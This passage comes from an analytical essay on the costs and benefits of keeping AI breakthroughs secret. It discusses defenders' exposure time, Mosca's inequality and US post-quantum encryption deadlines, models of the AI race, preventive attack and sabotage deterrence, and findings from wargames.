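For the 6-month defence, the company should publish if it thinks rediscovery is more likely than not. For the 48-month defence, it would have to be about 94% sure of rediscovery. Slow defenders need the earliest warning, but publication is also most likely to hurt them.

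The model weights every month of exposure equally, which is often wrong. A criminal gang with a new way into a widely used program may do most of its damage in the first week, and cutting exposure from 48 months to 45 would then help very little. Defenders also benefit before they have replaced everything. Suppose the slow group can replace its most important systems in the first 12 months of work. Those systems are exposed for two months if the group learns of the breakthrough ten months before the attack, and for twelve if it learns from the attack itself. Much of the value of an early warning to slow defenders comes from protecting the most important systems first.

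### Encrypted data and Mosca's inequality

Defenders can remove malware or patch a software bug once they find it, but Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that cryptography is a building block of other systems and takes many years to replace. Qryptonic (2025), a firm that sells help with such replacements, cites the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as saying that fully replacing one standard cipher, Triple DES, with its successor, AES, took 23 years.

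A second problem is that attackers can store encrypted traffic before anyone can break the encryption, and read it if that becomes possible. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". Upgrading to better encryption next year won't protect copies that a spy agency already holds.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued for this reason that systems meant to keep data confidential for a long time must switch to new encryption sooner than others. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* gives the rule now named after him. There is a problem if

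*X* + *Y* > *Z*

*X* is the number of years the data must stay secret, *Y* the number of years the switch will take, and *Z* the number of years until someone can break the old code.

The last message under the old encryption goes out in year *Y* and must stay secret until year *X* + *Y*. If the break comes in year *Z*, before that date, an attacker who kept a copy can read the message while it should still be secret. If the break also comes after the switch to new encryption, this exposure lasts *X* + *Y* − *Z* years.

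This is the exposure formula with one addition. If defenders start work today, *L* is zero, *D* equals *Y*, and *A* equals *Z*, so ordinary exposure would be *Y* − *Z*. Interception adds *X*. A bank loses nothing if it replaces its locks the day before burglars learn to pick them, but a ministry that replaces its encryption the day before a break can still lose years of old messages, because attackers may already have intercepted and stored them.

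A message sent today is at risk if *X* is greater than *Z*, however long the switch takes. Suppose an intelligence service sends a message naming an informant whose identity must stay secret for 30 years, and the code will be broken in 15. Anyone who copies the message today will be able to read the name in 15 years, when it must stay secret for another 15. The service can't get the copy back and probably won't know that it was made.

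*Z* is the hardest of the three to estimate. Utimaco quotes Mosca as putting the chance that a quantum computer would break some fundamental public-key encryption at 1 in 7 by 2026 and 1 in 2 by 2031, as of April 2015. No such break has become public. If none has happened in secret either, the chance of one by 2031 is 5 in 12 by his odds.

Newer estimates suggest that a much smaller quantum computer than experts once expected could break RSA-2048, a common form of the encryption system that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in the 1970s. Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration* reports that the estimated number of physical qubits (the basic units of a quantum computer) needed to break it fell from 20 million in 2021 to under 500,000 in March 2026. One design is said to need only about 10,000. Existing machines still can't break it.

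Those figures fell because researchers found better methods, and methods are the easiest kind of advance to hide. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that advances in quantum computing may not become public "until it is too late", depending on who makes them. A defender who relies on published work may therefore overestimate *Z*.

### The US deadlines

The White House's executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (22 June 2026) sets the main American timetable. It covers federal systems that the government classes as "high value" or "high impact". By 31 December 2030, these systems must use post-quantum methods for key establishment, in which two computers agree on a secret key. By 31 December 2031, they must also use such methods for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or a software update.

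The 2035 date in some press coverage applies to all but the most important systems. It comes from *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026), which the budget office sent to agencies two days after the order to explain how to carry it out. HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* describes five phases from 2026 to 2035, and Encryption Consulting lists the last as the migration of all remaining systems. A 2022 memorandum had already set a 2035 target for the whole government, according to The Hacker News (2026). The order therefore made the deadline for the most important systems four to five years earlier and left the deadline for the rest about the same.

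To see the effect of these dates, suppose that someone breaks the old encryption at the end of 2035, an invented date. *Z* is then nine years, counting from the end of 2026.

| Data must stay secret for (*X*) | System switches by the end of | Years to switch (*Y*) | *X* + *Y* − *Z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2030 | 4 | −2, so no exposure |
| 10 years | 2030 | 4 | 5 years |
| 3 years | 2035 | 9 | 3 years |
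| 10 years | 2035 | 9 | 10 years |

An agency that meets the 2030 deadline can still lose secrets if the break comes in 2035. If it sends a file in the last days of 2030 that must stay secret for ten years, an attacker who copied the file could read it for the last five. To protect all its ten-year secrets, the agency would have had to finish switching by the end of 2025, before the order existed.

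Signatures are different because an attacker gains little by storing them. Forging one becomes possible only after the break, so *X* is usually zero and only *Y* and *Z* need to be compared. The order's extra year for signatures is therefore reasonable. The main exception is equipment that checks updates with a permanent built-in key, since it may stay in use for decades.

The deadlines are also less strict and cover fewer systems than they appear to. MeriTalk reports that the budget office told agencies to mitigate "as much quantum risk as feasible" by the end of 2030, which leaves room for argument about what is feasible. The order directs agencies to help owners of private critical infrastructure make plans, but it sets no deadline for those owners. It excludes national security systems, which follow separate rules. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that, from 1 January 2027, new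 purchases for those systems must resist quantum attack.

### Missile submarines and faster science

Military defences are among the slowest to build and change. Work on the first of the US Navy's new Columbia-class submarines formally began in 2020 and is scheduled to finish in 2031, according to Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*. The navy plans to keep the class in service until late in the century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade.

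These submarines carry nuclear missiles and are valuable because they are hard to find. If an enemy destroyed a country's bombers and land-based missiles in a surprise attack, the submarines could still retaliate, which gives the enemy less reason to attack. A cheap way to detect them would weaken that protection.

In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. Ten years of research would then produce a century's worth of progress. By 2040, before the last of the twelve planned submarines was first deployed, sensing would be about fifty years ahead of what planners expected for the end of the submarines' lives.

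Under the exposure formula, secrecy can add more exposure when science moves faster. Suppose that in 2030 planners expect a sensor good enough to find the submarines in 50 years, and that a countermeasure would take 10 years to build. At the old pace of science, a rival could hide the decisive advance for three years without creating any exposure, because the navy would still have decades to respond. At ten times the pace, the sensor would arrive in five years, but the countermeasure would still take 10. The navy would then be exposed for five years even if it learned of the research on the first day, and for eight if it learned three years later.

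The tenfold figure is a supposition, and Pruet and colleagues say they avoid predictions. They note that AI is starting to show promise in the search for better superconductors, which could make very sensitive detectors practical at sea. They also note that nobody has confirmed a breakthrough. Even with a good detector, a rival would have to build and deploy thousands to cover an ocean, which would take time and might be visible. In the formula, *A* is the date when the network works, which could be many years after the discovery.

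Experts also disagree on whether AI will speed up science as a whole. Pruet and colleagues quote Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They also quote the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who argue that AI could slow science by making wrong theories yield good predictions, so that researchers keep those theories longer.

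Generous and colleagues offer some evidence that forecasts can fail badly. In a regular contest for predicting the shapes of proteins, accuracy on the hardest targets rose from about 14% in 1994 to 32% in 2016. Within a few years, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold reached an accuracy that an analyst extending that trend would have expected in the 2070s. This shows that a forecast can be wrong by half a century in one field, but AlphaFold is one of AI's greatest successes in science, so it is weak evidence about undersea sensing.

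The same paper says that the US national laboratories and the rest of the defence establishment lack the scale of effort needed "to avoid strategic surprise". It adds that Americans should take no comfort from the absence of public breakthroughs, since other countries would hide any that gave them an advantage. The point about secrecy is sound, but the claim about scale is a judgement by well-placed people, supported mainly by a comparison with the vast sums that companies are spending on AI. Generous and Cook work at Los Alamos, one of the national laboratories for which the paper proposes a large new AI computing centre. Pruet helped write both papers, so they aren't independent assessments.

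Their proposal is still useful, because it would let defenders discover threats without waiting for anyone to disclose them. The laboratories would set large numbers of AI agents to work on military problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding a faster way to factor large numbers. By the paper's rough figures, a small team of mathematicians might cost a million dollars per long-shot idea, while AI agents could generate and test a thousand candidate methods for a few hundred dollars. At $300 per thousand, an AI candidate would be worth trying even if its chance of success were only one three-millionth of the human team's. This comparison includes only the cost of generating and testing candidates. The search would also miss any threat that nobody thought to look for.

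### The adaptation buffer

Defenders may also get time because a new AI capability takes a while to spread. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an *adaptation buffer* and describes it as the gap between the most advanced models and the ones that everyone can get. During that time, defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

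The buffer exists because the cost of reaching any fixed level of AI performance falls quickly. The first model able to help a novice attack a power grid might need one of the world's largest data centres. A couple of years later, a similar model might run on a good gaming computer. Toner concludes that governments can't keep such a capability out of terrorists' hands indefinitely without extremely invasive controls, and that they should use the delay to make society harder to hurt. Her examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, storing protective equipment, and helping power and water operators improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had made a similar case for reducing the harm a given capability does once it has spread.

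Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay when a capability becomes widely available, for instance by keeping their newest models private for a while. People can also get better at forecasting capabilities, so that defenders start earlier. Withholding the method or the model helps delay availability, but hiding that the capability exists makes forecasting worse. A developer that does both may lengthen the buffer while preventing defenders from using it.

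After OpenAI finished GPT-4, defenders had 23 months to prepare before a comparable open model was released, but for the first seven the public didn't know what GPT-4 could do. The secrecy probably did little harm, because GPT-4 wasn't very dangerous. Open models now catch up sooner, so the same period of secrecy would matter more. If a developer keeps a capability secret for six months before releasing it, and an open model matches it four months later, defenders can use only four of those ten months to prepare.

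This assumes that the open model would have arrived at month 10 regardless. If its developers started work only because they saw the release, an earlier announcement would have brought their model forward too. For example, if an announcement at month 0 would have led to an open copy at month 4, defenders would have had four months either way, and the silence would not have reduced their time to prepare. Capability secrecy wastes the buffer only when others are approaching the capability independently. That is likely, since several laboratories are pursuing the same results, but nobody has measured how often it happens.

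Toner acknowledges that the plan could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive together, or the buffer might be too short for large changes such as rebuilding the security of a power grid. Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave no buffer because attackers would already have the models.

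### Warnings that defenders ignore

The most serious objection to premise 2 is that many defenders have had plenty of warning and done little with it. The mathematician Peter Shor published the quantum method for breaking public-key encryption in 1994. NIST announced a competition to find replacements about two decades later and issued the first standards in 2024. The most important federal systems have until 2030 to use them for key establishment. Shor's method has been public since 1994, so secrecy can't explain the delay.

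Some of the waiting was sensible. In the 1990s researchers weren't sure anyone would ever build a large enough quantum computer, as Daniel Gardham of the University of Surrey says in WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*. A $10 million defence isn't worth buying against a threat with a 5% chance of doing $100 million of damage, but it is well worth buying if the chance rises to 50%. Better information about the threat is useful partly because it can change this kind of decision.

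But institutions often have the information and still don't act. The former US navy secretary Richard Danzig told Pruet and colleagues that the military effect of AI depends mostly on how well armed forces absorb it, and that a feast is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut. Another expert they interviewed said the problem was a "visceral belief gap" rather than an information gap.

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a warning that failed. In late 1941 American codebreakers were reading Japan's diplomatic messages, and on 27 November Washington sent its commanders in the Pacific an explicit warning of war. The army in Hawaii expected sabotage and parked its aircraft close together so guards could watch them, which made them easy targets for Japanese bombers on 7 December. Radar operators detected the attacking planes that morning,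 but the officer they told assumed the planes were American.

Wohlstetter argued that the useful signals were buried in "noise", the much larger number of reports that pointed to other places or meant nothing. Historians can easily pick out the right signals because they know what happened next. She concluded that a country should not count on recognising a warning in time, and should build defences that can work without one.

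The parked aircraft are a particular problem for premise 2 because the warning made the defence worse. The commanders knew an attack might come but protected against the wrong kind. A vague announcement that AI has found "a serious weakness" could likewise weaken a hospital's defences if it led the hospital to spend its whole security budget on the wrong system.

Michael Handel's article *Technological Surprise in War* (1987) deals with new weapons, which are closer to a hidden AI advance. Handel counted an army as surprised, even if it knew about a weapon, when it had no countermeasure ready. He also thought the advantage from a new weapon was usually brief, because the side that introduces it often has too few or has no plan for exploiting its success, and the enemy adapts.

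More than a week before the German chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, a German deserter told the French about the gas cylinders and showed them his protective mask, but Allied commanders did little about it. The gas opened a gap of several kilometres in the Allied line, though the Germans had too few reserves nearby to take full advantage. Within days Allied soldiers were using improvised cloth masks, so a week's warning would have been enough to make them before the attack if commanders had acted on it.

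The model can include this kind of delay. If defenders wait *r* months after hearing of a threat before they start work, exposure becomes *L* + *r* + *D* − *A*. In the earlier example, defenders with a 6-month fix who hear at month 2 can wait four months without any exposure. If they wait ten, they start on the day of the first attack, as they would have without a warning. For defenders with a 48-month replacement, every month of waiting, including the first, adds a month of exposure.

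A warning about an AI capability may work better than the warnings in 1941 did. Analysts then had to guess Japan's intentions from fragments, whereas a company with a new attack can demonstrate it on the defender's own system, which is hard to dismiss as noise. An announcement without a demonstration is easier to ignore, especially in a field so full of exaggeration. Jack Shanahan, a retired US general who led the Pentagon's AI centre, told Pruet and colleagues that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it can't add four-digit numbers.

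Some defenders do respond to warnings. After the agencies' December 2026 warning about encryption, Cloudflare moved its deadline for the switch from 2029 to 2027, WSVN reports. But Cloudflare has skilled engineers and controls its own systems. Chris Hickman of the security company Keyfactor warned in the Free Press Journal article that critical infrastructure and organisations with few resources may struggle to move fast enough.

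Premise 2 therefore holds for defenders who can change their own systems and who learn enough to know what to change. It is close to false for others, such as a hospital with no money for repairs, because they would have been harmed even without secrecy.

Faster defences would help even if defenders learned of a threat only from the first attack. An organisation can list in advance where it uses encryption and buy systems that let it swap one method for another. If that cut the replacement time in the example from 48 months to 6, it would remove 42 months of exposure, compared with the 10 months removed by a warning at month 2.

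## How rival states act when they cannot see each other's progress

A state that makes an AI breakthrough has to decide whether to reveal it. Its rivals have to guess what it has, then decide how hard to compete and whether to attack. Secrecy between states can therefore do harm beyond reducing warning time, because a wrong guess can cause damage even when no breakthrough exists.

### Why states show some weapons and hide others

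A weapon can deter only an enemy who knows about it, but some weapons stop working once the enemy knows. Green and Long (2017) call these "clandestine capabilities" in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. A tank still works after the enemy has seen it, but a secret way into the enemy's missile controls may not, because the enemy can close it.

In the 1960s the US Navy was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines. American leaders kept quiet about it because they feared the Soviets would build quieter boats. A spy ring eventually gave the secret away, the Soviets built quieter boats, and the US needed years to recover some of its ability. But while this ability was secret, it could not deter Soviet leaders, who didn't know how vulnerable their submarines were.

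*Conceal or Reveal* (Green and Long, 2020) concludes that a state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could replace that capability and its rival would struggle to counter it. Both conditions held in 1983, when the Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet radio traffic to prove that the Soviets had shot down a Korean airliner. The US had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air defence forces were slow to change their procedures. Neither condition held for Canopy Wing, an alleged American programme for disrupting Soviet military command, so the US had good reason to hide it. The account of Canopy Wing comes from East German intelligence, and much of the other evidence about such programmes is also second-hand.

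Suppose a state has used an AI model to find 200 unknown flaws in the software running a rival's power grid. The state has a reason to hide them, because the rival could patch any one within days of seeing it. The state could demonstrate one flaw and still have 199, but the rival might then run its own models over the same code. If that search found 90% of the remaining flaws, the state would be left with about 20. Demonstrating a flaw is therefore low-risk only if the rival can't repeat the search.

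The two conditions conflict for an AI advance in submarine detection. The rival would need many years to build quieter submarines, which favours showing the advance, but the holder probably has no substitute for it, which favours hiding it. The rival could also move its submarines to other waters much sooner than it could replace them. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that Soviet submarines moved to protected waters near home as their missiles gained range and Western tracking improved. A state would therefore probably hide a new detector. If so, navies would get less warning than power companies, although navies need more.

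A state can sometimes get the benefits of both disclosure and secrecy by showing what a weapon does while hiding how it works (method secrecy without capability secrecy). According to Green and Long, in the 1980s the US let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were real while feeding them false technical information. A 1988 CIA assessment found no sign of a Soviet system that could counter the aircraft. Holmes also recommends this approach, and adds that a weapon kept too secret may perform badly because its users never practise with it under realistic conditions.

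Rivals have reason to be suspicious when a government announces an AI breakthrough without demonstrating it. The announcement could be meant to make them spend money on countermeasures to something they only partly understand. Mahnken describes disclosures with this purpose in *Selective Disclosure*. Disclosure can also help others copy the technology, a risk that Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) discuss in *Correspondence*, a published exchange with Green and Long.

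### A race in which knowledge adds danger

It seems natural that rivals would behave more safely if they knew where they stood. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model in which the opposite often happens. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, as follows:

1. Each team receives a capability at random, anywhere from 0 to a maximum called µ.
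2. Each team chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
4. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster that harms everyone.

For example, if a team with capability 1.5 chooses safety 0.9, it scores 0.6. A weaker team with capability 1.2 that chooses safety 0.3 scores 0.9 and wins, with a 70% chance of disaster.

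Teams value their own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. They value a rival's success at 1 minus their *enmity*, which runs from 0 to 1. A team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The model assumes the teams reach a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

Armstrong and colleagues compare three cases. The figures below come from putting two teams, enmity 1 and µ = 2 into their formulas.

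In the first case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Each has an even chance of winning if both choose full safety. A team that cut its safety to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning to about 55%, but its AI would fail one time in ten. Its chance of winning without a disaster would fall from 50% to 49.4%, so both teams choose full safety and the risk of disaster is zero.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability. A weak team knows it will probably lose a safe race, so it takes more risk. In equilibrium, each team sets its safety level at half its capability, so a team at 0.4 chooses 0.2 and one at 1.6 chooses 0.8. The stronger team still always wins. Its capability averages 4/3, which makes its average safety 2/3 and the risk of disaster 33%.

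In the third case, everyone's capability is public. The weaker team drops all precautions, and the leader can afford only as much safety as it has lead. The average risk rises to 42%, but that average hides large differences between races:

| Capabilities of the two teams | Risk if each knows only its own | Risk if both are public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 and 1.6 | 10% | 80% |
| 1.4 and 0.2 | 30% | none |

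Public knowledge of the teams' progress is dangerous when they are close, because the leader can see that a small sacrifice of safety will decide the race, but it helps when they are far apart, because the leader can see that it doesn't need to hurry.

Changing the assumptions changes the risks, and sometimes their order:

| Teams | Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All are public |
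|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the last row, capabilities differ so little that cutting corners can overturn any lead, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge. With five teams, the two are almost equally safe. Lower enmity reduces the risk, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust and merging projects.

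Secrecy cannot produce the conditions in the safest column, because a state that hides its programme from rivals still knows a good deal about it. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which route would work. Developers who can measure each new model are much less ignorant. The practical comparison is therefore between the columns for private and public knowledge, which show 33% and 42% in the first row.

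The model also has no defenders. The disaster is an accident with the winner's own AI, and nobody can use information about a rival to patch software or build a countermeasure. The result is therefore consistent with premise 2, but it adds a risk that the premise leaves out. The same announcement that helps a hospital prepare could make a competing laboratory careless.

### When luck decides the race

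The 2013 model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the model, limit it to two states, and add luck. A state's chance of winning becomes

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead))

where the lead is the difference between the two scores and *m* is the *decisiveness* of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 77% if *m* is 6, and 98% if *m* is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model turns into the earlier one.

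Luck makes corner-cutting less worthwhile, because a slightly higher score buys only a slightly better chance of winning. This strongly affects two well-matched states whose capabilities are public, and both restore their precautions. If capabilities are private, a weak state still cuts corners, and now it sometimes wins by luck. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, with µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, public knowledge is safer when *m* is below 6 and private knowledge is safer when *m* is above 6.

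At those settings, the 2013 formulas, which do not account for luck, give a risk of about 49.5% whether or not rivals can see each other's progress. Secrecy would then make almost no difference at the extreme where the earlier warning about public knowledge should apply most strongly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the model with two Cold War cases. In the late 1950s Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles but didn't let anyone check. The US Air Force believed the Soviets were far ahead, and the US quickly built its own. By 1961 it had 40 and the Soviets had 4. The Soviets' hidden weakness had provoked the race. The satellite Sputnik, launched in October 1957, was the opposite case. Everyone could see it, neither country was far ahead, and the US hurried to respond, launching its own satellite less than four months later.

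Decisiveness can change during a race, as it did with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more certain that a bomb would work, and the US raced to build one for fear of Germany. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one. But the Americans continued their project after Germany had clearly lost, so ignorance of German progress can't explain all of the risk they took.

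These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they don't test the model. The missile race was mostly about how many missiles each side had, and there is little evidence that either side cut safety to win it. The model also leaves out states choosing what to reveal, lying about their progress, and spying, all of which happened in these races.

With those limits, the two models suggest that concealment lowers the danger of accidents when hostile rivals are close and effort reliably decides the winner. It raises the danger when luck matters more, or when one side is far behind and the other can't tell. In AI, developers get fairly predictable gains from larger training runs, which makes effort more decisive, but finding a new training method depends more on luck. American and Chinese companies appear to be close in their public releases.

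A hidden breakthrough would change the last of these facts by making the real gap large. In both models, revealing a large gap calms the race, since the laggard sees that it can't win. Outside the models, the laggard could instead attack the leader.

### Sudden dominance and preventive attack

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, fear that one state could use AI to gain a "strategic monopoly" on power. It might do this by inventing a weapon that neutralizes its rivals' nuclear forces, or with *superintelligence*, AI far better than people at nearly all mental work. Rivals who expected this might attack first, while they still could. Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, asked US senators what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million of the best programmers. NSI's *Artificial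 General Intelligence’s Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary of a talk he gave, includes the related worry that nations rushing to be first could miscalculate.

The fear depends on a small lead growing into a permanent one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains how an intelligence explosion could do this, by letting the leader's models improve faster than its followers'. Suppose a state is three months ahead when its AI doubles the speed of its research. If the follower never gets the same boost, the lead after a year equals fifteen months of work at the old pace. If the follower gets the boost three months later, it stays three months behind, although each month now contains twice as much progress. Whether a three-month lead is enough for dominance depends on what the leader can build in that time.

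The political scientist James Fearon doubts that any such lead in AI would let a state defeat a nuclear power. He contributed to Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania. To disarm a nuclear rival, an attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all its weapons at once, using a plan it could never test in reality. The defender could use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect its systems from networks, or find other ways to deliver warheads. Fearon is more worried that AI will help small groups build biological or chemical weapons.

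That is a strong argument about what a careful attacker would dare to do. It is less useful for predicting what a frightened government might believe, as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection. Such a government might strike because it thinks a rival is about to gain the power to disarm it, even if the rival could never do so.

Secrecy can make a preventive attack more or less likely. Suppose a government puts the harm from attacking at 20 and the harm from a rival's dominance at 100, in invented units. It expects to gain by attacking if it thinks the chance of dominance is above 20%. A rival whose real chance is 5% would be safer if it could prove this, because under secrecy the government's estimate might rise to 25%. A rival whose real chance is 40% is safer hiding it. Secrecy therefore makes an attack less likely on dangerous projects and more likely on harmless ones, and outsiders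 can't easily tell the two apart.

There is some historical evidence that governments hesitate to attack a rival's programme. Hendrycks and colleagues cite American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The US did not attack, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to respond with. If the US or China attacked the other, the risk of retaliation would be much greater.

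Mueller divides the ways of avoiding an attack into defence, threats of retaliation and reassurance. Hiding a facility is a form of defence because an enemy can't bomb it without finding it. Openness is a form of reassurance, so a government that hides its laboratories to protect them gives up some of its ability to reassure its rivals.

Sarah Kreps argues in the same volume that the main danger is the long period of uncertainty before advanced AI arrives. She thinks a faster and more open race could be safer because states would know more about what to expect. Miles Brundage, also writing there, argues in effect that speed is dangerous because competitors already cut corners on safety. The race models support part of each view. Openness can prevent mistaken fears, but if it reveals that two rivals are nearly level, it can lead them to cut corners as Brundage describes.

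### Threatening to sabotage a hidden project

Hendrycks and colleagues think the fear of attack could keep the peace. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear standoff known as mutual assured destruction. Under it, no state would try to gain a monopoly through AI, because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. Rivals would start with spying, then secretly damage training runs, then openly attack computers or power supplies, and bomb data centres only if all else failed.

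The obvious difficulty is that nobody can sabotage a project they haven't found. Deterrence can still work, because the builder doesn't know whether a spy has found it. What matters is the builder's own estimate of the danger. Let *q* be the chance, in the builder's view, that a rival finds the project in time, and *r* the chance that sabotage then succeeds. If success is worth *G* and sabotage costs the builder *C*, the threat deters only if

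*qr* > *G* / (*G* + *C*)

Suppose sabotage works 90% of the time. If losing the project would cost as much as success would gain, the threat of sabotage deters the builder only if it expects at least a 56% chance of discovery. If success is worth four times the loss, the chance of being both discovered and successfully sabotaged must exceed 80%, so the chance of discovery must be at least 89%. The threat works least well on a state that believes AI will bring it world dominance, which is the kind most important to stop, because such a state might value success so highly that even near-certain discovery wouldn't deter it unless the punishment was equally severe.

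Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would probably discover a secret project. They say a spy could penetrate most companies with only an unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, the office messaging service. This seems reasonable for today's commercial laboratories, whose staff carry phones and use ordinary messaging software. A military project that banned both would be harder to penetrate, and satellite images wouldn't show what its computers were doing.

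Spying can also produce false alarms. Suppose 5 of 100 large data centres host a dangerous project, and spies flag 4 of them but also flag 10 of the 95 harmless ones. Only 4 of the 14 flagged sites would be dangerous, so a state that attacked them all would mostly hit ordinary businesses. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this problem and propose using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a site is obeying the rules. Inspectors would still miss undeclared sites.

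The means of sabotage are also secret. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, but a hidden route into a rival's data centre is a clandestine capability of the kind that Green and Long describe. Proving that the route exists would help the rival close it, and the rival may not believe a claim made without proof. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, which helps a saboteur hide an attack. But if the builder blames bad luck, the attack delays one project without deterring the next.

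MAIM therefore seems more likely to work against a large project that rivals already suspect than against a secret breakthrough. A state might discover a secret breakthrough only after the developer had trained the model and copied it to other sites, and destroying the original data centre would then achieve little.

### What players did in simulated races

Nobody has observed a real race to superintelligence between great powers, so researchers have used games in which people play the governments and companies. The most extensive experience comes from *Intelligence Rising*, a tabletop exercise in which teams playing the US, China and leading AI firms compete to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between September 2020 and July 2024.

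Players often hid their actions. They made wide use of cyber operations, especially for spying, and often stole a model's trained *weights*, the numbers that let someone run a copy. Companies tended to stress safety to governments while giving it a low priority internally. Even when teams agreed to slow down, they found it hard to trust each other, and deception was common. Players on the losing side often used military force to stop the winners from deploying their AI.

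Two other findings weaken the idea of a single hidden winner. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time, and theft may have helped keep the leaders close. Good outcomes almost always required competitors to cooperate, which was hard to achieve and usually took government intervention.

The evidence is useful mainly for finding possibilities that planners have missed. It consists of what three people who ran the games recalled in structured interviews, and it doesn't include a measured rate for each kind of action. The designers also built the game to explore a race, so how often players raced partly reflects the rules. Players know that a simulated war will kill nobody, which probably makes them bolder, and they may enjoy a deception that would end a real official's career.

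*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise that dealt more directly with uncertainty about a rival. In six sessions at RAND, participants advised the US president on reports that China would spend $200 billion to reach *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) within 12 months. AGI is roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The participants then heard that an American company claimed to have reached AGI and wanted government help.

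Participants had to decide whether to believe either claim. Their advice depended heavily on whether they thought the first to build AGI would keep a lasting advantage. Those who thought so favoured a more aggressive response, even if that meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it. They also wanted the government to be able to assess such claims quickly for itself.

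The Chinese programme was part of the script, so the exercise can't show how Beijing would respond to American secrecy. But informed people in the exercise drew different conclusions from the same uncertain report. That makes Mueller's concern about perception more believable, although it isn't independent of the other RAND work. Predd wrote the paper that Mitre based his testimony on, and helped edit the collection that includes Mueller's essay.

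### The US-China incident channel

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on advanced AI, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. Washington called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing used the name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement, according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

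A channel of this kind lets each government tell the other something but does not oblige it to. Even a duty to report incidents would be much narrower than a duty to disclose capabilities. In 1971 the US and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation, but neither had to say how many weapons it owned. Only later treaties, such as the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, required the two sides to exchange lists of weapons and accept inspectors. A hidden AI model that works as its owner intends causes no incident, so an incident channel could function perfectly and give no warning of it.

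More extensive arms control would be difficult. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that military and civilian AI are often identical, so inspectors would need extensive access to a country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that sets standards for telling the two apart, such as special hardware or watermarks for military systems. This could reduce false alarms about ordinary data centres, but it would do little about a state hiding a military breakthrough, because that state would have no reason to label it.

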